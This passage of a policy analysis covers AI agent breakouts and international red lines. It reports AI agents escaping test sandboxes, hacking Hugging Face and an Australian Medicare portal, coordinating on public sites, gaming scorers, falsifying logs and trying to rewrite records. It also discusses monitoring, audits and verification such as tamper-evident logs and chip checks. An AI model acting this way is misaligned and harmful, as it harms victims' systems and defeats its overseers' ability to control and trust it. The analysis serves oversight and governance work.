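| Agents on Tencent's cloud and Alibaba's map service | 28 September to 8 October | Swarmchasers, a group of outside researchers | The public on 14 October | An acknowledgement by Tencent, tighter network controls |

### The five steps in the Hugging Face case

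The first step of enforcement is to state a measurable limit, and OpenAI had one. Many of the agents were not supposed to reach the internet, which can be checked without volunteers or a panel of experts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended access through the company's package server to 26 May. But the limit was not a tripwire, because nobody was required to act when an agent broke it.

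The second step is to find out that a system is near or over the limit. OpenAI's technical report contains a remarkably frank record of how this went:

- **27 June.** A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a test of hacking skills and find the message board. The staff on call advise that there is no need to stop the test.
- **5 July.** After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal server. OpenAI takes it offline and fixes what it finds.
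- **7 July.** The hacking tests resume. Agents are back on the internet the next day.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it, without knowing whose.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July.** Another alert shows that agents are attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.
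- **20 July.** The two companies compare stolen credentials and realise that they are probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI found its agents because they also attacked the company's own systems. It might otherwise have taken longer, although Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation and would probably have traced the attack eventually.

OpenAI had software that could read the agents' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but did not run it during these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software's detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the comparison makes it look more effective than it is.

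The third step, judging the evidence, fell to whoever was on call on 27 June. They had found the message board, so better detection alone would not have helped. They seem to have asked whether there was enough reason to stop the test, and decided there wasn't. OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most severe alerts, so responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied that rule to the June alert, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the attack.

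The fourth step was stopping the agents. Hugging Face shut them out of its own systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. The IDAIS scientists had wanted every copy terminated immediately. OpenAI needed ten days to find them all, even though the copies were on its own machines. It also kept the models in encrypted storage, which is sensible for an investigation but falls short of the termination the scientists wanted.

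No public authority took part in the detection or the response. Hugging Face informed the police, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, but American prosecutors would generally have to show that a person intended the break-in. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a Chinese filing or a licence required only before release would not have covered it. EU lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applied. If training runs had to be registered, as the scientists proposed in Beijing, a government would at least have known that the model existed.

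The last step is to inform others. On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. The software industry has an established routine for reporting flaws, and OpenAI followed it within a day. OpenAI had no similar routine for reporting that its agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May, and the public learned of that only after the attack.

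### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, investigate how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at the company's offices for a total of six days and took no payment.

The reviewers established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that some 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had an interest in playing down these findings. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the reviewer from Redwood, writes that the agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it.

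Their findings also matter for the "verifiable" red lines proposed in Shanghai, which depend partly on computer logs. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents made the log show a false result, though these were small experiments and easy to notice. The agents also tried to rewrite records of what they had already done, but the reviewers did not see them succeed in altering the transcripts used in the review. An auditor should still insist on logs that the agents cannot access.

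OpenAI decided what the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the reviewers to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and internal investigation, so the reviewers could say much more about the agents than about the people supervising them.

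The Republican senator Josh Hawley complained that the reviewers could not question the main model and that OpenAI had removed important details about it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Both could be right, because Hawley wants to know about the model and OpenAI's decisions, while the reviewers were studying the agents' behaviour.

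METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material for security reasons or to protect trade secrets. This is much better access than six days in an office, but a company that chooses what its examiners see could steer them away from its worst mistake, even unintentionally.

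### Whether the agents crossed a red line

The Beijing red line on cyberattacks rules out any system that can cause serious harm on its own. Whether the Hugging Face attack crossed it depends on what counts as serious harm and what counts as a system acting on its own.

If "cause" refers to what actually happened, the agents probably did not cross the line. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and reached some internal data. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. But the line forbids the ability, and agents with administrator powers over a company's servers could plausibly have deleted its data or held it to ransom. On that reading they crossed the line, and the model may have had the ability before the attack began.

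The phrase "on its own" is also open to argument. No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had given them hacking tasks and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so a defender of the company could argue that people unintentionally set up the attack. The text also refers to a single system, whereas hundreds of agents shared the work. It would be odd if agents could stay within a red line by dividing an attack among themselves, so a legal text should explicitly cover groups of agents.

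The Beijing line on power seeking arguably fits better, because it concerns behaviour. Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. The scientists left open whether that was an "undue" increase in power. OpenAI reported stolen credentials and test answers but no copied weights, so the line on autonomous replication does not seem to apply.

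The Medicare breach would not violate the Beijing wording on cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the agent read non-public statistics and, according to OpenAI, no personal health records. A simpler rule, that no agent may enter a computer system without the owner's permission, would cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases and be easier to check, but it would also cover very minor intrusions. Shutting down every copy of a model makes sense after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not after an agent reads one restricted page. States could adopt the simpler rule, investigate any violation, and require a shutdown only in serious cases.

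### The 84 days before Australia knew

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June. The company learned of this in August, while reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days therefore passed before OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out, and the remaining 10 to 40 came after. A 24-hour rule like the one in the International Health Regulations could have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would have required OpenAI to watch its agents while they worked, or the agency that runs the portal to notice the intruder.

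Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and that it had learned to report even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

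Kwon's admission should worry anyone designing an incident channel, because a government cannot warn other governments about a breach it has not noticed in its own computers. Australia is considering requiring companies to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome this. Such a law would encourage companies to report quickly, but it could also discourage less scrupulous ones from checking their old logs closely. It would therefore need to be accompanied by a duty to monitor agents.

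### Pauses, inquiries and a lawsuit

The companies imposed the most immediate consequences on themselves. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI says its measures significantly set back its research, and there is no reason to doubt it.

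The controls were still not enough. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving the release is roughly what companies agreed to do under the Seoul commitments, but OpenAI alone decides when the model is safe enough to release.

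American officials began by asking questions. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September, with a deadline of 1 October. He called it "reckless" to have continued testing after detecting the agents' behaviour. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate.

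On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over these attacks. Reuters reports that Bonta relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. He wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. A case like this can take years, but if he wins, a judge could tell a company how to test a model it has not released, which no official was in a position to do in July.

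Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and "just a smattering of publicly available information". It allegedly withheld the full list of incidents. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and points to its published investigation. It argues that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that all large developers have.

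No court has tested these claims yet. But if Bonta is right about the list, an official who could issue subpoenas was still relying on the company's own account four months after the attack, and a foreign government would have even less information.

The lawsuit is also some evidence against the worry that governments will protect a company they profit from. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped California turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but only after the attack had become widely known.

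### Why the incidents are hard to count

Bonta cites 80 known incidents at OpenAI. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and METR has documented dozens of cases across the major developers. These figures measure different things. One incident can affect several organisations, and some of METR's cases may have stayed within a company's own network.

All the figures also depend on how hard people have looked for incidents. OpenAI is searching its tests back to November 2025, which involves about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. The search will probably find more cases, even if OpenAI's agents now behave better than they did in the summer. A company that searches less will report fewer incidents and may look safer than it is. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, which is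 reassuring only as far as its search was thorough.

Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times each company had run its agents. Eighty incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming, while eighty in a billion would suggest that breakouts are rare but still dangerous at a large scale. It is also unclear from the known cases whether breakouts are becoming more common, because companies began searching seriously only after July.

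Outsiders have found some incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate. In *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*, Thorbecke finds it remarkable that loosely organised hobbyists do so much of this work. Hobbyists can find agents that leave traces on public websites, but would probably miss one that quietly reads a private database.

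### Fewer incidents in China, or fewer disclosures?

Tencent's statement of 16 October seems to be the first time a major Chinese company has acknowledged that agents on its systems acted outside their intended bounds. *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, in The Indian Express, reports that Tencent was using the agents to evaluate other developers' models and found no sign of deliberate targeting. Nothing suggests that the agents broke into private systems. Tencent did not volunteer the information, as it made the statement two days after Swarmchasers published its findings.

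Another supposed Chinese breakout turned out to be much less serious. In August the American start-up Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had escaped a test environment to find answers on the software platform GitHub. The model had cheated, but it had not broken in anywhere. AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* explains that the testers had left GitHub on the list of permitted websites, which they acknowledged two days later.

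A Reuters review of more than 200 documents found no case of agents running on Chinese models escaping to the wider internet (Baptista and Chen, *Chinas AI agents can lie and scheme*). It did find at least 20 studies or evaluations in which such agents deceived people, tested boundaries or showed other worrying behaviour, mostly in controlled experiments.

Chinese models may be less capable of breaking out. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggested in September that Chinese developers might not encounter such cases until their models advance further. The American centre's assessment of GLM-5.2's hacking skills also suggests this. However, a lag of a few months would only delay the problem.

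Less disclosure is just as plausible an explanation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that incidents in China "might not be publicly reported". Chinese developers have faced less public scrutiny than American ones, and no employees have come forward as they did in San Francisco. Much of what is known about the American incidents also comes from one victim, Hugging Face, which noticed an intruder and said so publicly. That led OpenAI to search its old tests, where it found the Medicare breach. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have faced a similar report or carried out a similar search, so some may not know what their own agents have done.

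The absence of Chinese cases is therefore weak evidence that Chinese agents are safer. Chinese regulators may know more than the public does, because companies are supposed to report significant incidents to them under TC260's emergency guidelines. The US government would learn of such a case only if the Chinese government chose to share it, perhaps through the channel the two governments agreed on in September.

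## The call for a UN-backed agreement by the end of 2026

No treaty obliges China or the United States to stop a developer whose AI system crosses a red line. On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on such a treaty. Marcus writes in *AI red lines* that Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, presented the appeal to the Assembly.

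The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, fifteen months after the call was published. It also calls for the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then.

The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that the first signatories included ten Nobel laureates and staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the summer of 2026 the two organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories. The people included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several Chinese scientists from the IDAIS meetings, such as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Z.ai is the only leading developer that signed as a company.

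The signatories include former heads of state and ministers, but no government has signed. Some signatories had reservations. Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, couldn't fully endorse the word "soon" in the call's warning that AI could far surpass human abilities.

### The three parts of a treaty

The organisers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee both.

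The call's organisers deliberately don't endorse a specific list of prohibitions and leave that to scientists and diplomats, but their examples include autonomous replication and help with weapons of mass destruction. They report that the same six subjects came up at every workshop they held after the launch: weapons uplift, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. People who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, so this is modest evidence of what governments would accept.

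Agreeing on the wording of red lines is harder than agreeing on their subjects. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that negotiators first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then work through the cases in between until little uncertainty remains. There would be many such cases for power seeking, because the article's tentative wording covers any action that leaves a system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. An agent that rents a hundred extra servers to finish its user's work might cross that line.

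The independent body would check compliance but would not punish anyone. Under the organisers' plan, national governments would license advanced systems, require audits and impose severe penalties. The organisers think the international network of testing institutes could help check compliance. China was not a founding member of that network, so it would have little reason to trust the results unless a Chinese institute joined.

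### What the organisers expected from the UN

The text of the call gives the UN no task. Its signatories address governments and leave open where they should negotiate. The UN's role appears only in the explanatory answers on the campaign's website, where the organisers sketch a possible timetable:

1. The UN's new scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines that are technically clear and verifiable.
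2. States endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026.
3. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance consults scientists, companies and civil society, and publishes a list of red lines in July.
4. By the end of 2026 the General Assembly welcomes the list and invites states to negotiate. Alternatively, ministers from a group of willing states launch the negotiations themselves.

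The fourth step falls well short of the call, because states that have only begun to negotiate have no agreement to enforce. The organisers seem to have known that the demand in the text was unrealistic. A campaign can reasonably ask for more than it expects to get, but doing so makes the deadline harder to judge.

### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. The panel has 40 members, with Ressa and Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs, and presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the length of software task that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling those agents lag behind. The panel also warned that by the time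 evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. That is a sensible way to keep American, Chinese and other experts on one panel. But it means the panel can report that control methods lag, but can't tell governments where to draw red lines.

In September the panel published a brief on AI agents that describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the panel concluded that there is no guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. The brief is much closer to the organisers' concerns than the briefs planned on the environment and children. But the finding that control may fail does not yet define a forbidden act that an inspector could test for.

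The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at over 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries. The summary's recurring themes were access to AI, infrastructure and skills, human rights, children and cooperation. According to CADE, the summary records "emerging areas of convergence" but no agreed list of red lines.

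The written submissions before the meeting help to explain this. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with few data centres may reasonably worry more about being left behind than about the safety of AI developed in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate an earlier UN agreement on digital technology. She told Goldberg, the host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that some developing countries had suspected safety rules were a way to deny them the technology. They feared a treaty like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few states keep weapons that the others give up. Dwan sees more agreement on safety now, but says it is very recent.

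At the UN, "red lines" also often means limits on how people use AI. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge and then turned to red lines, beginning with human rights. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked in September for internationally agreed red lines. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) adds that he wanted independent verification and common safety limits. Officials who support red lines may therefore have quite different lists in mind.

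The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, the last session covered by its mandate. The panel's mandate runs for three years.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, a year after the Global Call, a group of serving leaders made a more cautious appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) names 22 signatories, two of them Finnish, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

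The American, Chinese and British leaders and the French president are not on the list. The statement remained open for others to join.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" with three tasks:

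- set standards
- enable verification
- convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds

The third task resembles the tripwires in the Venice statement, except that member states would meet to discuss any result that crossed a threshold. If the 25-point result exceeded the institution's threshold, the meeting would have to take place within three weeks to matter, and the leaders did not propose that it could stop the release.

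The leaders set no deadline, and they committed to very little by using the word "explore". Still, they are serving heads of government, so their officials can start work on a proposal immediately. The call also attracted countries that work with both China and the United States. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended China's AI conference in Shanghai in July, a month after his country joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

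### How inspectors could check compliance

Different red lines need different kinds of evidence. An inspector has to test a model to learn whether it makes it easier to build weapons, but needs records of a system's actions to learn whether it copied itself. If states also limited the size of training runs as an early warning, someone would have to track the chips.

Audits are the most developed method. Inspectors interview staff, read documents and repeat tests. METR and Redwood Research learned a great deal in six days at OpenAI, but the company chose what they could examine. No team with experts from a rival state is publicly known to have audited a leading developer. Audits also miss any model the company hides.

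Software records can show what an AI agent did if neither the agent nor its developer can rewrite them. One established technique gives each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated partly from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. A company that sent inspectors the latest fingerprint every day could not alter earlier records unnoticed, and the fingerprints would reveal nothing about its model. Web browsers already use a similar method to check websites' certificates.

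A company can still leave things out, because the fingerprints show only that nobody changed the record, not that every machine was keeping one.

Inspectors could also check the records of a training run. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would rerun a short stretch of training from one copy and check whether it produces the next. Researchers have tried related methods on small models. On large ones, tiny differences between chips make it harder to get the same result twice. The inspector also needs access to the weights and training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets.

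**Mechanisms on chips** could give inspectors information that does not depend on the developer's own records. The simplest shows roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends a request that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software of this kind for its customers.

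Other designs would make a chip record how much computing it does, or stop working without a renewed permit. These are mostly research proposals, and they would not affect the millions of chips companies have already bought.

A rough calculation shows why chips are nevertheless attractive to inspectors. Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every training run above 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, might manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days. A secret run of that size in 90 days would take about 32,000 of them. If the country has declared a million such chips, the secret run uses 3.2 percent of them. Inspectors who examine the records of 100 chips chosen at random would miss all of the guilty ones with a probability of

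0.968^100 ≈ 0.04, or about 4 percent.

Newer chips are faster, so a violator would need fewer of them and inspectors would have to check more. The method also fails if the violator uses chips that the country never declared. The size of a training run is only a rough indication of what the model can do, so inspecting chips could not have revealed the 25-point result.

| Method | What it could check | How mature it is |
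| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits | Weapons uplift, safeguards, how managers handled a result | In use, on terms that companies set |
| Tamper-evident records | Whether an agent copied itself or left its test environment | Common in other software, without an agreed standard for AI agents |
| Rerunning parts of training | Whether a training run was what the developer declared | Small research trials |
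| Location checks on chips | Whether chips are where their owner claims | Software exists, but is optional |
| Chips that measure or limit computing | The size of a training run | Mostly designs |

Trust is another problem with chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Chinese officials who suspect that American chips contain hidden switches are unlikely to welcome officially required ones, and American officials would be just as wary of a Huawei chip with self-reporting features.

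A treaty signed now would therefore have to rely mainly on audits and records, which suit autonomous replication better than weapons uplift.

### What governments told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, had called it. Xinhua's Chinese-language report sets out the French and Russian positions, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the British one. With the American and Chinese speeches, they compare as follows:

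| Government | Who should make the rules | What it asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Each nation's own lawmakers | International talks, but no global regulator |
| China | States together, with the UN at the centre | Shared technology, and legal oversight of large technology companies |
| France | States together, within the UN | Stronger safeguards and a global mechanism for governing AI |
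| Britain | Governments together, working with industry | Rigorous testing, access to what companies know, one set of global standards |
| Russia | Each state for itself | Dialogue between governments, by consensus |

Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States, said it "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he argued that each country's representatives should legislate for their own people. The principle is respectable, but Congress has passed no law on the most advanced models, and the principle does not help people in other countries. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach of the Medicare portal. He had signed the leaders' call two days earlier.

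The United States objects to bodies that could constrain American developers, but not to every international text on AI. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement that favours a pro-growth approach.

dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes China's ambassador, Fu Cong, complaining of major powers that use their technological edge "in their quest for digital hegemony". The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) finds that Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. It remains unclear how much oversight of Chinese laboratories Beijing would accept. The UN currently has no power to inspect them, so Beijing gives up little by supporting its central role.

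### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Tanner and colleagues report that, a year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and any country may join.

WAICO's main purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and mentions no power to test models, inspect companies or set thresholds. As described there, WAICO would not enforce red lines.

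WAICO might still matter for red lines. Many of the governments that put capacity first in Geneva will find computing power and training more attractive than another safety standard. If WAICO later wrote standards, its members might adopt them along with the technology. The conference's participants also called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and for global emergency mechanisms against terrorists and criminals who misuse it. Chinese diplomats could build on those calls if Beijing wanted WAICO to deal with safety.

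China's absence from the September call seems odd, because China supports the UN and the leaders asked UN members to create the new institution. One likely reason is the demand that independent evaluators get enough access to assess a model before release. Another may be that most signatories are European or American allies, although South Africa and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS with China. China may also have preferred to promote WAICO.

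### A missed deadline and a new one

By early December 2026, governments had not reached an international agreement on AI red lines. They also had not announced formal negotiations for one, the last step in the organisers' timetable.

The organisers had also suggested the Group of Seven as a route, but it produced little. Its leaders discussed incident sharing in France in June, but their declarations did not mention the group's existing process for AI developers.

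In their latest account, from the summer, the organisers reported "sustained momentum", with six workshops held in six months and talks with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They did not say whether governments would meet the deadline. Their claim that leaders including Vice President JD Vance had supported binding international guardrails is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios told the Security Council.

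It would be unfair to call the campaign a failure because of the end-of-2026 deadline. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier. But the summer's breakouts must account for much of that increase, and the speeches that mentioned AI did not necessarily mention red lines.

On 24 November Guterres set a new deadline, asking countries to agree within a year on how to manage the risks of AI through a framework that includes every country, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wants common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of verifying risks, and credible, independent oversight.

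This resembles the organisers' three parts, although a baseline can be much weaker than a prohibition. Earlier that month, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, had called the choice of Guterres's successor critical. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to press governments to keep to the baseline.

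### A binding treaty or smaller steps

Supporters of a treaty argue that if countries rely on national rules alone, they will be tempted to weaken them to keep developers from moving to countries with weaker ones. A treaty would also let a government restrict its own companies without fearing that it is losing the market to a rival. And it could outlast the politicians who signed it, although a president can withdraw, as Trump did in 2019 from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

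The organisers point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a strong example of what verification can achieve. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But diplomats worked on the convention for over a decade, and chemical weapons don't improve as quickly as AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the organisers also cite, shows the risk of having no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining.

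The UN talks on autonomous weapons show what can happen without the major powers' support. After more than a decade of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two more years on a possible accord, without committing to binding limits. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States, and that a proposal by seven countries to start real negotiations failed.

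Red lines for civilian developers might do better, since no army would have to give up a weapon it already uses. But some of the same governments would be negotiating, and their armed forces are also interested in many of the most capable models.

Other countries could try to go ahead without the United States and China, as most of the world's states did when they banned landmines in 1997. The organisers cite that treaty as encouragement, but AI is much more concentrated. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 percent and China about 15 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty without either would cover at most about a tenth of it. Its members could try to make up for this by closing their markets to uncertified AI, as the Beijing scientists suggested, but they would need a great deal of unity.

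Even if the United States signed a treaty, the Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority, which seems out of reach while the president opposes the idea.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended smaller steps to the Security Council. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he would begin with narrow agreements that every state can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and would have governments work on shared evaluations and common testing standards. Sam Altman also asked for common standards and quick reporting of incidents. At the same meeting, Bengio wanted states to agree first on what counts as an AI incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

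Amodei's ban would be easy to sign because it would change little. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits making biological weapons by any method, and his ban would restrict the people who use AI rather than the companies that build it. The ban would be much more useful if it also required each state to test its developers' models for weapons uplift before release and report how it tested them.

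Executives also have an interest in a slow process, which leaves their companies free of new limits in the meantime. That interest doesn't make Amodei wrong. Verification is so immature that a comprehensive treaty signed next year would contain many promises nobody could check.

States could combine the two approaches in a framework convention, which the article on the OECD's site mentions. They would sign a short treaty with general duties and add detailed protocols later. Governments did this for the ozone layer with a 1985 convention that required very little and a 1987 protocol that limited the chemicals responsible. A first AI protocol might cover only autonomous replication, requiring each state to run an agreed test at home and report failures.

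Agreeing on a framework convention first and adding protocols later seems more promising than either waiting for a complete treaty or signing separate declarations. The risk is that states sign the framework and never agree on a protocol. In the ozone negotiations, the visible hole over Antarctica added urgency, and companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. Including a deadline for the first protocol in the convention would help a little, though the deadline in the Global Call did not.

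## National enforcement with international reporting, and the US–China incident channel

A government that refuses foreign inspectors can still promise to warn other governments. National enforcement with international reporting asks for little more than that. Each state polices its own developers and owes other states only three kinds of information:

- **Incidents.** The state gives notice when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm that could reach other countries.
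- **Crossed thresholds.** It gives notice when a model passes an agreed level of capability, even if nothing has gone wrong.
- **Rules.** It publishes the limits it sets for its own developers and explains how it checks them.

States could set different limits. China might suspend a model that gives novices a gain of 20 percentage points, while the United States might allow it with extra safeguards. Each country would only have to tell the other the result and how it responded.

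A state gives up almost nothing by publishing its rules, since most of them are already public. Reporting an incident is embarrassing, but the victims may find out anyway. Reporting a crossed threshold puts the state at the greatest disadvantage, because a rival learns of a capability it might never have discovered.

### Why it suits governments that refuse inspections

Under this model, foreigners would not enter laboratories, read China's lists of censored words or have a say over American releases. The White House objects to international control of AI, but notifying other governments would not give them control. An American president could also make the arrangement as a political commitment, which doesn't need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does. Two governments could start it and let others join later.

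Rivals have done this before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile launch, including the launch area and expected impact area. When Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, in February 2023, it ruled out further inspections under the treaty but said it would keep sending the launch notices.

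Satellites can detect a missile launch, though, so a government gains little by hiding one, whereas outsiders can't see a bad result from an AI test. An AI channel would therefore probably be most useful for events that the other side might notice and misread, such as an intrusion by a runaway agent, and less useful for finding out what a rival's laboratories have built.

### The September agreement

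Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The incident channel dates from the Washington meeting.

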